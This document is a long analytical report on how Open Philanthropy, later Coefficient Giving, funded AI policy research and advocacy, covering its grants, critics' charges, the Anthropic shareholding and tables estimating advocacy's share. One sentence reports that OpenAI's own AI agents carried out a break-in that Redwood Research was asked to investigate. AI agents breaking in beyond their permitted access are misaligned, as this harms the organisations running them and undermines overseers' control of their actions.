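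That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk, and in May it added $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. He was the first director of CSET and had also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted to keep the plan private because it was unfinished. The spokesman also said that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict rules kept funders from influencing them.

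Muehlhauser had published his 12 ideas, which centred on licensing, two days before Alstott's email. So the head of the funder's AI policy programme and a scientist at one of its grantees were promoting the same measure in the same week. Bordelon reported no evidence that either had asked the other to do so, and they may simply have agreed, as people in a small field often do. Alstott must also have written the plan before most of the money could have had any effect. Still, the email documents an attempt to persuade Congress. A list of placements doesn't show such attempts, and Green-Lowe's count by job title would have left this one out.

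On 14 December 2023, a day before Politico reported on RAND's part in shaping President Biden's executive order on AI, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The federal agency was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to pay for outside research. The committee leaders asked how it would choose the recipients, and complained that AI safety researchers too often cited one another and went without serious outside review. They were concerned about how the agency would spend public money and did not accuse the fellows of acting improperly. But their complaint about the quality of the research matters to a funder that had justified its early grants as a way to give officials good advice.

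The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the charge against Horizon, this time about limits on chip exports to China. The newspaper acknowledged that national security hawks also tend to favour those limits. An official who supports them after working with a Horizon fellow may therefore have learned the argument from somebody else.

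### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The critics Bordelon cited feared that the donors were distracting Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, made almost the opposite accusation against them, arguing in a post on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He called the groups responsible the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology.

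Weiss-Blatt documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

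Part of this criticism is sound. A senator who hears the same warning from ten organisations may take it for ten independent opinions, even though one donor funds most of the organisations and their staff have read the same books. Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the field, describe it in similar terms in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They call it an "elite-led project" with close ties to its major donors, trace its ideas to a few institutions and one influential blog, and partly accept two other scholars' description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture". If those shared ideas are wrong, funding more groups will mostly repeat the error.

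To support his claim about the public, Sacks would also have to show that people would trust AI if the donors had kept their money. But until 2023 Open Philanthropy paid mainly for reports and training that few voters ever saw, and Campos and Schiff say the public paid little attention to the subject compared with climate change or animal welfare. Many critics of AI also had nothing to do with these donors. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing in Congress about AI and civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who shared their concerns and distrusted both the companies and the donors, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's side had far more money and was much better coordinated.

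Some of the money went to a group that addressed the public. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and organised the May 2023 statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The grant may have helped the organisers collect signatures and attract journalists, but it does not explain why the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

#### What the $3 billion includes

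In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of the field's funding with a total of nearly $3 billion. The total combines grants already made with projections of future giving, so although it is far more than her 2025 figure, it doesn't show that donors tripled their spending in a year. The projected money can't have persuaded anyone yet. Projections are also unusually uncertain in this field because many of the expected donors hold shares in AI companies, and the prices of those shares could change a lot before the donors give.

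Even past grants are hard to total. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that recipients of grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund faced clawbacks after FTX collapsed. Anyone adding up the field's money has to decide whether to count the sums that were returned.

The total also includes technical research. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical AI safety research in 2025. Much of that pays for experiments on models, and a scientist who looks for signs of deception inside a network is not lobbying. The results may later alarm a legislator, and a critic could fairly say that this is one reason donors pay for them. But they may also help a company build a product that customers trust. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was also for AI safety, and it would be hard to describe that grant as funding a campaign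 against the AI industry.

Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few donors supply much of the money for AI safety, but the $3 billion total does not show how much went to changing laws. An estimate of spending on political influence would have to leave out the projections and most of the technical grants, and separate policy research from advocacy.

### The Anthropic shares

In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, then a new company founded by former OpenAI staff. He was also a non-voting observer on its board. In 2023 he told Politico that he had invested to promote safety, and he promised to put any returns "entirely" back into philanthropy.

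He and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the stake was worth $500 million and that its returns were to be reinvested. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and The New York Times reported that day that the holding would be worth billions. In an extract copied in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), Levine explained that the couple had given up the shares so that they would not profit personally from a sale. He declined to name the nonprofit, which may be Good Ventures or another body, so outsiders cannot check who decides when to sell.

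The two reports allow a rough estimate of what the couple's stake is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. If the $500 million figure was based on the March valuation, the couple owned about 0.8 per cent of the company; if it was based on the September one, they owned about 0.27 per cent. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gives the company's value at listing as $1.5 trillion. At that price the stake would be worth between about $4 billion and $12 billion, less any dilution from later share issues. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so even the lower figure equals several years of its grants.

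The shares give their owner little control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The more serious concern is that the prospect of a large gain could influence the funder.

The couple's gift of the shares addresses only part of that concern. It removes their personal profit, provided that the nonprofit is independent of their private finances. But a grantmaker who wants to prevent malaria or pandemics may care a great deal whether there will be another $5 billion to spend on that work. Even with nothing to gain personally, that grantmaker could hesitate to fund advocacy for a law that would halve Anthropic's value.

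Coefficient Giving has since accepted this reasoning for its own investments. Under its October 2026 policy, it donates new equity at once, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in a company it funds. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping AI policy work "credibly independent". The policy applies "going forward", and the announcement does not mention the couple's older stake in Anthropic. If new shares in a small security company could make its AI policy work look less independent, the same must be true of billions of dollars in one of the largest AI developers.

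Some of the people involved also had personal connections to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic hired him in early 2025, according to another article in Fortune (2025). Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Matheny joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 and left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. These connections could affect someone's judgement even if no money were involved, because people tend to trust the intentions of those they know well.

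Future gifts from Anthropic's staff could matter more than Moskovitz's shares. Pollard reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new money. Just 1 per cent of the founders' pledge would exceed everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

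Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what investors think the companies are worth. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so money from those shares cannot explain past grants, though the hope of receiving it could affect current ones.

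### Do the grants favour Anthropic's policies?

Most of the policy programme's main ideas predate Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic, which suggests that his shares did not shape the grants. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and launched CSET in 2019. CSET's early work on chips also preceded Anthropic's founding, so the company's later support for export controls does not explain that work.

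If the claim were right, the funder's staff and grantees would also have avoided policies that Anthropic opposed, but in 2023 several of them did not. Muehlhauser put licensing at the centre of his list in April while he sat on Anthropic's board, and Alstott and Matheny recommended it to Congress. In June Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Their support for licensing is the clearest evidence against the claim, although Anthropic's public position may not have been the most profitable one for it.

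Raji argued that licensing would help Anthropic whatever Clark thought of it, because only a few large companies could meet the requirements. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies, not start-ups or independent researchers. Both may be right, but about different firms. A start-up that makes a small model for hospitals would pay nothing under a rule limited to frontier systems, but one that wanted to compete with Anthropic would have to pay for licences, tests and security before it could earn anything from its best model. Anthropic could spread the same costs over far more customers.

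The record since 2025 fits the critics' view better. Open Philanthropy's job notices dropped licensing and put transparency first, and Berger and Oehlsen praised California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025. The funder's stated goals moved towards a policy that Anthropic supports while the value of the shares was rising quickly. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suited it, and he could cite this shift as support.

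But Open Philanthropy had other reasons to change its goals. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, Republicans controlled Washington, and almost anyone trying to pass an AI law in 2025 would have asked for less than in 2023. Anthropic was responding to the same politics. The change therefore doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy was protecting its donors' shares or had learned what legislators would accept.

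A better test would be a policy that threatens Anthropic's plans and still has some chance of passing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Mowshowitz also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. A grant to campaign for strict limits on automated AI research, binding on every developer, would directly oppose that plan. If Coefficient Giving made several such grants, the charge of bias would be hard to sustain. If it made none, critics would have a better case, but they would still have to rule out Levin's worry that radical demands damage the cause as the reason.

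On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A slowdown would probably cost the nonprofit money, so his statement counts against the idea that he is protecting the shares. It is weaker evidence of what his grantmakers will fund, because it doesn't require anyone to draft legislation.

On this evidence, the holding did not create the programme or stop people close to it from promoting licensing. It is unclear whether the holding has since made the programme more cautious. The owners could remove much of the suspicion by naming the nonprofit and selling the shares, or by giving them to a charity not involved in AI policy.

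### Set beside the industry's money

The AI industry has also spent heavily on politics, and much of its money goes directly to elections, which charities may not join.

| Money | From | For |
|---|---|---|
| About $2.9 million | Open Philanthropy | The first class of technology policy fellows |
| $15.5 million | Open Philanthropy | RAND's work on AI and biosecurity, 2023 |
| $10–30 million in the first year | Open Philanthropy | Grants by the person hired for the 2023 advocacy post |
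| $20 million | Anthropic | Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards |
| $25 million | Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump |
| More than $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future's starting fund |

The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. appears in federal election filings for 2025. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. *How Greg and Anna Brockman Became MAGA Megadonors*, by McEvoy, Palazzolo and Varnham O'Regan, describes a couple who had avoided publicity before deciding to become a presence in national politics. MAGA Inc. campaigns on far more than AI, so not all of the money counts as spending against AI regulation. Moskovitz has also given money to politicians as a private citizen, separately from his foundation's grants. Jacobine's extract describes him as one of the country's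 biggest Democratic donors.

Anthropic's $20 million, announced in February 2026, shows the industry spends on more than one side. It also means some groups funded by Coefficient Giving may want the same laws as a campaign that Anthropic pays for, which will do little to reassure critics of the shares.

Opponents of AI regulation began with far more money for elections than Open Philanthropy expected its new advocacy officer to distribute in a year. The four technology companies had 299 federal lobbyists, more than five times the number of advocates Green-Lowe counted in the whole field. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the lobbyists also work on tax, antitrust and privacy, and some have other clients.

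However, dollars may be a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future has to buy advertisements in expensive races, and its candidates may still lose. A fellow in Open Philanthropy's first class cost about $191,000 and could spend a year in the office writing a bill. At that price, $100 million would pay for more than 500 fellows.

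## How much of the money went to advocacy

In public records, only a few million dollars a year of Open Philanthropy's AI funding clearly went to advocacy. The most obvious example is a two-year, $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) group founded in 2023 that lobbies on AI in Washington. Open Philanthropy made larger grants for policy research in the same years. The totals depend heavily on what counts as advocacy, and outsiders cannot trace all of the money.

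### The Action Fund's tax returns

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's total spending is no guide to AI advocacy, although a shift towards lobbying should appear in its accounts. Spending peaked in 2021, two years before the AI team advertised its first advocacy post. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in its database of nonprofit tax returns, lists expenses of $24.1 million in 2019, $15.0 million in 2020, $89.3 million in 2021, $55.3 million in 2022, $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024.

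Most of the money went to other causes. According to Kindora, a site that helps charities look for funders, the fund's largest grants in recent years were $11.5 million and $6.4 million to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which works on criminal justice, and $7.7 million to a campaign on malnutrition. California YIMBY, a housing group, received about $3 million in one year, roughly as much as ARI received in another year.

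Four of the fund's grants matter most for AI policy.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Kindora's year | Fiscal year it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP Action, an affiliate of the Institute for Progress | $341,660 | AI policy | 2024 | 2023 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $400,000 | Policy change on the challenges of AI | 2024 | 2023 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2,948,728 | General support | 2025 | 2024 |
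| GovAI | $400,000 | General support | 2025 | 2024 |

Kindora dates the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's finances and grants a year late, so anyone who copies its dates will put the growth of AI advocacy in the wrong year. The fund's accounting year ends in December, and its latest return on ProPublica is for 2024. Kindora's "2025" figures for revenue, assets and expenses match that return. The 29 grants Kindora lists for "2025" add up to $16.8 million, the same total that Grantable, a similar site, gives for 2024 in its profile of the fund.

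The 21 grants that Kindora dates to 2024 seem to be from 2023. They total $34.1 million, twice the fund's actual total for 2024. Grantable reports that the fund's grants fell by 52.9 per cent in 2024, which implies a 2023 total of about $35.7 million, close to Kindora's figure.

With the years corrected, the two AI policy grants of 2023 total $741,660, or about 2 per cent of what the fund gave to named American organisations that year. In 2024 ARI alone received 17.5 per cent. The share rose partly because the fund gave much less to other causes, and partly because ARI's grant was four times as large as the two earlier grants together. The 2023 figure may be too low, because IFP Action received another $1.2 million that year for work on "various public policies". The Institute for Progress works on immigration and science funding as well as AI, and the grant's purpose line doesn't show how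 much was for each.

Some of the fund's earlier AI grants had little to do with changing laws. Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on the 2022 return, lists $89,000 for weekend research contests on AI alignment and $24,978 for a student group at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Even in 2024, the Action Fund paid $400,000 to GovAI, a research institute. The fund had stated in its 2022 tax return that grantees might use its money for research and public education as well as lobbying. A payment from the fund is therefore a reason to examine a grant more closely, but not proof that the grant paid for lobbying.

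### The grants since 2023

Open Philanthropy's own grant pages add several advocates that are missing from the Action Fund's list, presumably because another body paid them.

Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* puts the ARI grant at $3 million, slightly more than the tax return does. The difference is probably an accounting discount for money to be paid in a later year. ARI's revenue in 2024 was $5.24 million, according to Siviq, which republishes nonprofit tax returns. If ARI recorded the whole grant that year, as nonprofits usually do, Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of its income.

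The Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) received another $3 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*, CRI does "AI-related issue promotion", policy research and development, and education. ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024, so the two seem to operate as a pair, with ARI for campaigning and CRI for research and education. Together they received $6 million from Open Philanthropy, twice the amount a search for ARI's name would find.

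Global Shield, which campaigns for policies to reduce catastrophic risks of all kinds, received two grants totalling $2.32 million over two years. Open Philanthropy described the work as "advocating for policy measures", starting in the United States and Australia. It filed the grants under both AI and biosecurity, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, was one of the first organisations that Open Philanthropy openly paid to advocate on AI, and one of the first it stopped funding. It received $552,500 in June 2023 for what Good Ventures records as "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety". It later received another $423,500, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*. An exit grant gives a group some money to operate on as the funder's support ends.

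RAND was the largest recipient on the research side in these years. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for AI in 2023 and, at about the time of the ARI grant, another $5 million for Jason Matheny to spend as he chose. A further gift of $2.5 million, which Muehlhauser recommended, also seems to date from 2024. Open Philanthropy said Matheny had assigned it to a technology policy training programme and a research fund to produce information for policymakers.

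Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $600,000 over three years and $400,000 over two years in November 2024, following another grant the month before. It also gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 for papers, round tables and policy briefings on AI governance. The Effective Institutions Project received $400,000 for research, outreach and advice to donors, and AI Risk Explorer, a website for policymakers, received $212,510.

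Arranged by the year of the award, some of the main traceable grants for AI policy since 2019 are these.

| Year | 501(c)(4) groups | Other grants for advocacy | Research, advice and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None known | None known | CSET, $55m |
| 2020 | None known | WestExec, $0.5m to write and distribute a report | GovAI, $0.5m |
| 2021 | None known | None known | CSET, $46.9m; technology policy fellows, $2.9m |
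| 2022 | None known | None known | GovAI, $2.5m; Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, $0.4m |
| 2023 | IFP Action, $0.3m | Foundation for American Innovation, $0.6m; Federation of American Scientists, $0.4m | RAND, $5.5m |
| 2024 | ARI, $3.0m | CRI, $3.0m; Global Shield, $2.3m | RAND, $7.5m; GovAI, $1.0m; three smaller grants, $1.2m |
| 2025 | Not yet public | Not yet public | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $11.5m |

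Some of these dates are approximate. Open Philanthropy listed the $2.5 million GovAI grant among others from around the start of 2022. Several of the 2024 grants are listed next to grants with firmer dates, and one or two may fall just outside the year. The $5.2 million that the Center for AI Safety received in late 2022 is hard to classify, because the centre does technical research and also organised the public statement on extinction risk.

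Even so, the timing of the grants fits the organisation's own account of when it changed. Before 2023, the only grant that hints at advocacy is the one for the WestExec report, though Open Philanthropy also paid for Richard Danzig's speeches in 2017 and 2018. Small grants to advocates appear in 2023, the year of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas and the first advocacy post, and multimillion-dollar grants appear in 2024.

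### Three ways to count

The strictest measure of advocacy counts only grants to 501(c)(4) groups. A broader measure adds grants to charities and projects that Open Philanthropy described as advocating or promoting a cause. The broadest includes grants for any work meant to influence policy, including a think tank's briefings.

For 2024, the broader count works out as follows.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
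| ARI | $3,000,000 |
| CRI | $3,000,000 |
| Global Shield | $2,320,000 |
| **Advocacy** | **$8,320,000** |
| RAND, two gifts | $7,500,000 |
| GovAI, two grants | $1,000,000 |
| Tony Blair Institute | $636,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $400,000 |
| AI Risk Explorer | $212,510 |
| **Research, advice and outreach** | **$9,748,510** |
| **All of these grants** | **$18,068,510** |
| **Advocacy as a share** | **46%** |

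Advocacy's real share was almost certainly lower than 46 per cent. The calculation covers $18 million, while the AI governance team said in late 2023 that it aimed to give away over $100 million a year. The missing grants include research funding for GovAI in October 2024 and for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in April 2024. The list also came from a search for advocates, which would tend to overrepresent them.

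The same $8.3 million is 8 per cent of the $100 million aim, so the two methods give a range. The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the list includes every advocacy grant and that actual spending matched the aim.

| What counts as advocacy | Share of the traceable 2024 grants | Share of a $100m budget |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to 501(c)(4) groups | 17% | 3% |
| Those, plus charities and projects described as advocating | 46% | 8% |
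| All work meant to influence policy | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The middle row's figure of 46 per cent depends on two judgements. It falls to 29 per cent if CRI belongs with the researchers, and to 42 per cent if only half of Global Shield's money was for AI. Global Shield may also have a 501(c)(4) arm, and adding all of its money would raise the strict count from 17 per cent to 29 per cent.

The same arithmetic for 2023 gives 5 per cent for 501(c)(4) groups, or 19 per cent counting the two think tanks that Open Philanthropy paid to advocate or change policy. Those shares exclude money that Open Philanthropy had promised earlier. CSET was still receiving $55 million over five years from January 2019 and $38.9 million over three years from August 2021. Spread evenly, those two grants come to about $24 million for 2023. Including that money lowers the 19 per cent share to about 4 per cent.

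ARI's grant also looks small compared with the team's later budget. The $2.9 million in the tax return covers two years, so the annual amount is about 1 per cent of the $150 million a year that the team said in early 2025 it hoped to distribute. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, puts the team's actual giving in 2025 at over $140 million. The notice describes the portfolio as including "policy research and advocacy" but gives no figure for either.

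The $8.3 million is also slightly below the $10 million to $30 million that Open Philanthropy had expected its first advocacy recruit to direct within a year, though one unpublished grant could close the gap. Both the planned and the traceable amounts are a small part of the team's budget.

Under the broadest definition, almost everything the AI governance team funds is advocacy, including GovAI's research, since GovAI's staff hope governments will use it. It is therefore more useful to compare the team's funding with the whole AI programme. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". The governance team's $140 million for policy work was 40 per cent of the programme if the $351 million includes it, and 29 per cent if it is additional.

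Critics who see one large effort to shape AI law use something like this broad definition, while Green-Lowe uses something close to the strict one when he complains that hardly anyone pays for advocates. Both can cite real grants. But the broad definition is a poor test of whether Open Philanthropy changed, because CSET's reports and briefings were also meant to influence policy. By that definition, Open Philanthropy was already funding advocacy on a large scale in 2019, and little changed in 2023.

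### What outsiders cannot trace

General support is the largest problem in estimating the advocacy share, because ARI does more than lobby. In 2024 it spent $2.08 million on its programmes, of which 65 per cent went to advocacy and lobbying, 26 per cent to policy research, and 9 per cent to communications and coalitions. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to ARI is the clearest advocacy grant on record, but if ARI divides it the same way, about $780,000 will go to research.

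Grants to think tanks create the opposite error, an undercount of advocacy. Jeff Alstott worked at RAND when he sent his licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff, but no grant database would class that as advocacy. If a tenth of the $9.7 million for research, advice and outreach in 2024 paid for persuasion of that kind, advocacy's share of the traceable grants would rise from 46 to 51 per cent. Few think tanks publish accounts detailed enough to check this.

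Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, counts 226 AI grants on the organisation's website for 2025, worth about $400 million. Its compiler could not establish how much the organisation gave in unpublished AI grants. The amount can't be worked out from Coefficient Giving's own totals either, because they may overlap. If the $351 million and the governance team's $140 million are separate, they come to $491 million, about $90 million more than the published grants. If one includes the other, there may be no gap.

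Advocates probably make up a larger share of the unpublished grants than of the published ones, which would mean that the published grants understate advocacy. Levin worried in 2023 that too much openness could undermine the groups Open Philanthropy worked with, and some of the organisations on Green-Lowe's list did not want to be known for AI safety. University laboratories rarely have such a reason to hide a donor, though this comparison rests on a guess about motives.

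The Action Fund gave away $37.4 million in 2024, but its returns list only $16.8 million in grants to named American organisations. Most of the other $20.5 million probably went to foreign groups and to individuals, as in 2022, when the fund gave $17.5 million abroad and $5.4 million to individuals. Some of that money may have paid for campaigns on AI law in Europe or Australia, but those grants would not appear in Kindora or Grantable.

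Donations that Open Philanthropy's staff steer but the organisation does not make are even harder to find. For example, Good Ventures was reluctant to fund right-of-centre advocacy. When other donors fund it, the grant pages don't list their gifts as Open Philanthropy's, though its staff may have found the group, judged its plan and introduced it to the donor. Because of that reluctance, advocacy probably makes up a larger share of the missing money than of the listed grants.

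The returns are also out of date, because the latest covers 2024 and Coefficient Giving's grantmaking has grown very quickly since. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were $168 million in 2024 and are expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its advocacy funding grew at the same rate, grants to groups like ARI would now total tens of millions of dollars a year, but no public document yet confirms or rules that out.

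From 2026 the payments may also be split between two funds. AI Analytics' *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund* records a second 501(c)(4) at the Action Fund's address in Palo Alto. The tax authorities recognised this second fund in January 2026, and it has no published accounts so far. Anyone who follows only the Action Fund could see its AI grants fall and wrongly conclude that the funder was losing interest in lobbying.

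### Replaced or added

Open Philanthropy added advocacy funding while continuing to fund research. From 2019 to 2021 it awarded CSET about $102 million, an average of $34 million a year. In 2025 its AI governance team gave away over $140 million. Work other than advocacy would have received less than CSET's yearly average only if advocacy had taken more than about $106 million, or three-quarters of the total. Open Philanthropy expected each person it hired for advocacy in 2023 and 2025 to direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year, and even $30 million is less than a third of $106 million.

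"Everything else" covers more than policy research, since the team also funds training and technical work such as methods of testing models. But individual research grants grew too. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11.5 million over two years, more than ARI, CRI and Global Shield received together, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In 2026 Muehlhauser and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. The renewal is more than double what Epoch had received in the previous four years and about 23 times the ARI grant.

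Research no longer received nearly all of the money. GovAI had received nearly $3 million over four years, and ARI received as much in a single grant about a year after it was founded. A small research group comparing the two could reasonably feel that Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm had shifted toward advocacy, even while its total funding for research was rising.

Advocacy could still have displaced some research, because investigating advocacy groups took staff time, which was scarcer than money. But the team had grown since Muehlhauser complained in 2023 of having too few people. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that the team had eleven people and was hiring more to work on policy engagement and advocacy.

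## What the funder declined to support

Open Philanthropy published many of its grants but not its refusals. Like most funders, it turned down the vast majority of the proposals it came across. Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 that most of the guesses he had heard about why it declined proposals were wrong. He said the staff very often thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another funder would suit the project better.

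A group missing from the grant list may have applied unsuccessfully, received an unpublished grant, or never applied. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Green-Lowe's lobbying group, said publicly that it had sought money from Open Philanthropy without success. PauseAI and ControlAI, which want to stop the most advanced AI development, are not known to have applied to Open Philanthropy or received a grant from it.

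### What the public calls invited

In 2024 Open Philanthropy began inviting anyone to propose work on AI governance. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* named six subjects.

| Subject | Work the staff wanted |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Tools and standards, such as tests of models and security for their weights |
| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement |
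| Frontier company policy | Practices that developers could adopt or have to adopt, such as incident reporting and outside audits |
| International AI governance | Routes to multilateral agreement, and better cooperation between key states |
| Law | Work on liability and antitrust, and sound legal drafting of AI policies |
| Strategic analysis | Research into possible threats and how fast AI may advance |

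For five of the six, the staff described the work as "developing and vetting" something. They neither listed nor excluded campaigning for a law. They ruled out only work with little relevance to catastrophic risks and proposals that suited another of the funder's calls, and they were willing to consider exceptional ideas on other subjects.

The staff also gave 22 examples of work they might fund: seven pieces of research, eight training programmes, and seven events, tools and publications. These included CSET's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* and the Horizon fellowship. The example closest to lobbying was a website to track safety commitments, policy proposals and legislation. Advocates could reasonably have concluded from the list that the call was not meant for them, even though Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million at about the same time.

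In a footnote, the staff said general support could go to 501(c)(4) groups. But they set a higher standard for general support than for a single project, and wanted a record of success in the same kind of work. They also discouraged proposals for new organisations with several aims. A first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. ARI's grant and CAIP's entire budget of $1.6 million a year were both within that range.

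In October 2024 the staff had more applications than they could handle, and they warned that they would now reject some proposals they would previously have investigated. They did not plan to give feedback on most initial applications, so a rejected group usually couldn't tell whether the staff disliked its plan or had no time for it. A grantmaker who left the AI governance team in 2026 recalled that, for lack of staff, the team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that might have been good enough.

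Muehlhauser thought good proposals were scarce. The call for proposals may have been part of the reason, since a funder that advertises for research will mostly hear from researchers. But staff also approached groups directly, so the call was not the only way to get a grant.

The final version, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, kept the same six subjects and added a statement that the organisation was nonpartisan and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum". The request closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained that it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps. It expected its AI governance giving to grow in 2026 and thought it would probably issue more calls.

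In late 2025, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that many countries lacked "policy development, advising, and advocacy". He also wanted groups to advocate for better model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. He said these gaps existed mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. His team's approach was to design an organisation, look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money. This favours advocacy projects that the staff think of themselves and leaves them less time for advocates who arrive with different plans.

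In September 2026 Coefficient Giving appealed to founders more publicly with *Project Tailwind*, which offers money and help to people who will create "the research, technologies, and institutions" needed to deal with advanced AI. Its organisers compare AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which already have safety institutions such as certification authorities, trial regulators and deposit insurance. Governments set up many of these institutions by law, so somebody would have to press legislators before AI could have equivalents. The organisers' introduction doesn't mention that work, but it is an advertisement for founders rather than a set of rules, and Watney's policy team is looking for founders of its own.

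### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch post said it wanted to build a "stop button for AI" in the US government. It had drafted legislation for a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. The legislation would also make developers strictly liable for extreme harm. CAIP openly told officials it was worried about human extinction. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a small programme that funded similar projects.

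CAIP was asking Congress for much of what Muehlhauser had tentatively favoured in his 12 ideas two months earlier.

CAIP published its full model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans, giving more work to private auditors and less to officials. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would have to pay for audits. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a release if it was not satisfied. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. Groups of people could sue after a disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage. CAIP wanted the government to be able to order a pause in AI development, but did not ask for one.

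By May 2025, according to Green-Lowe's first post in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or about 18 a month. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, some of which would have given a safety office more power. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check this claim. None of the three bills passed. Three offices quoted CAIP's support for their bills in press releases, which is easier to verify.

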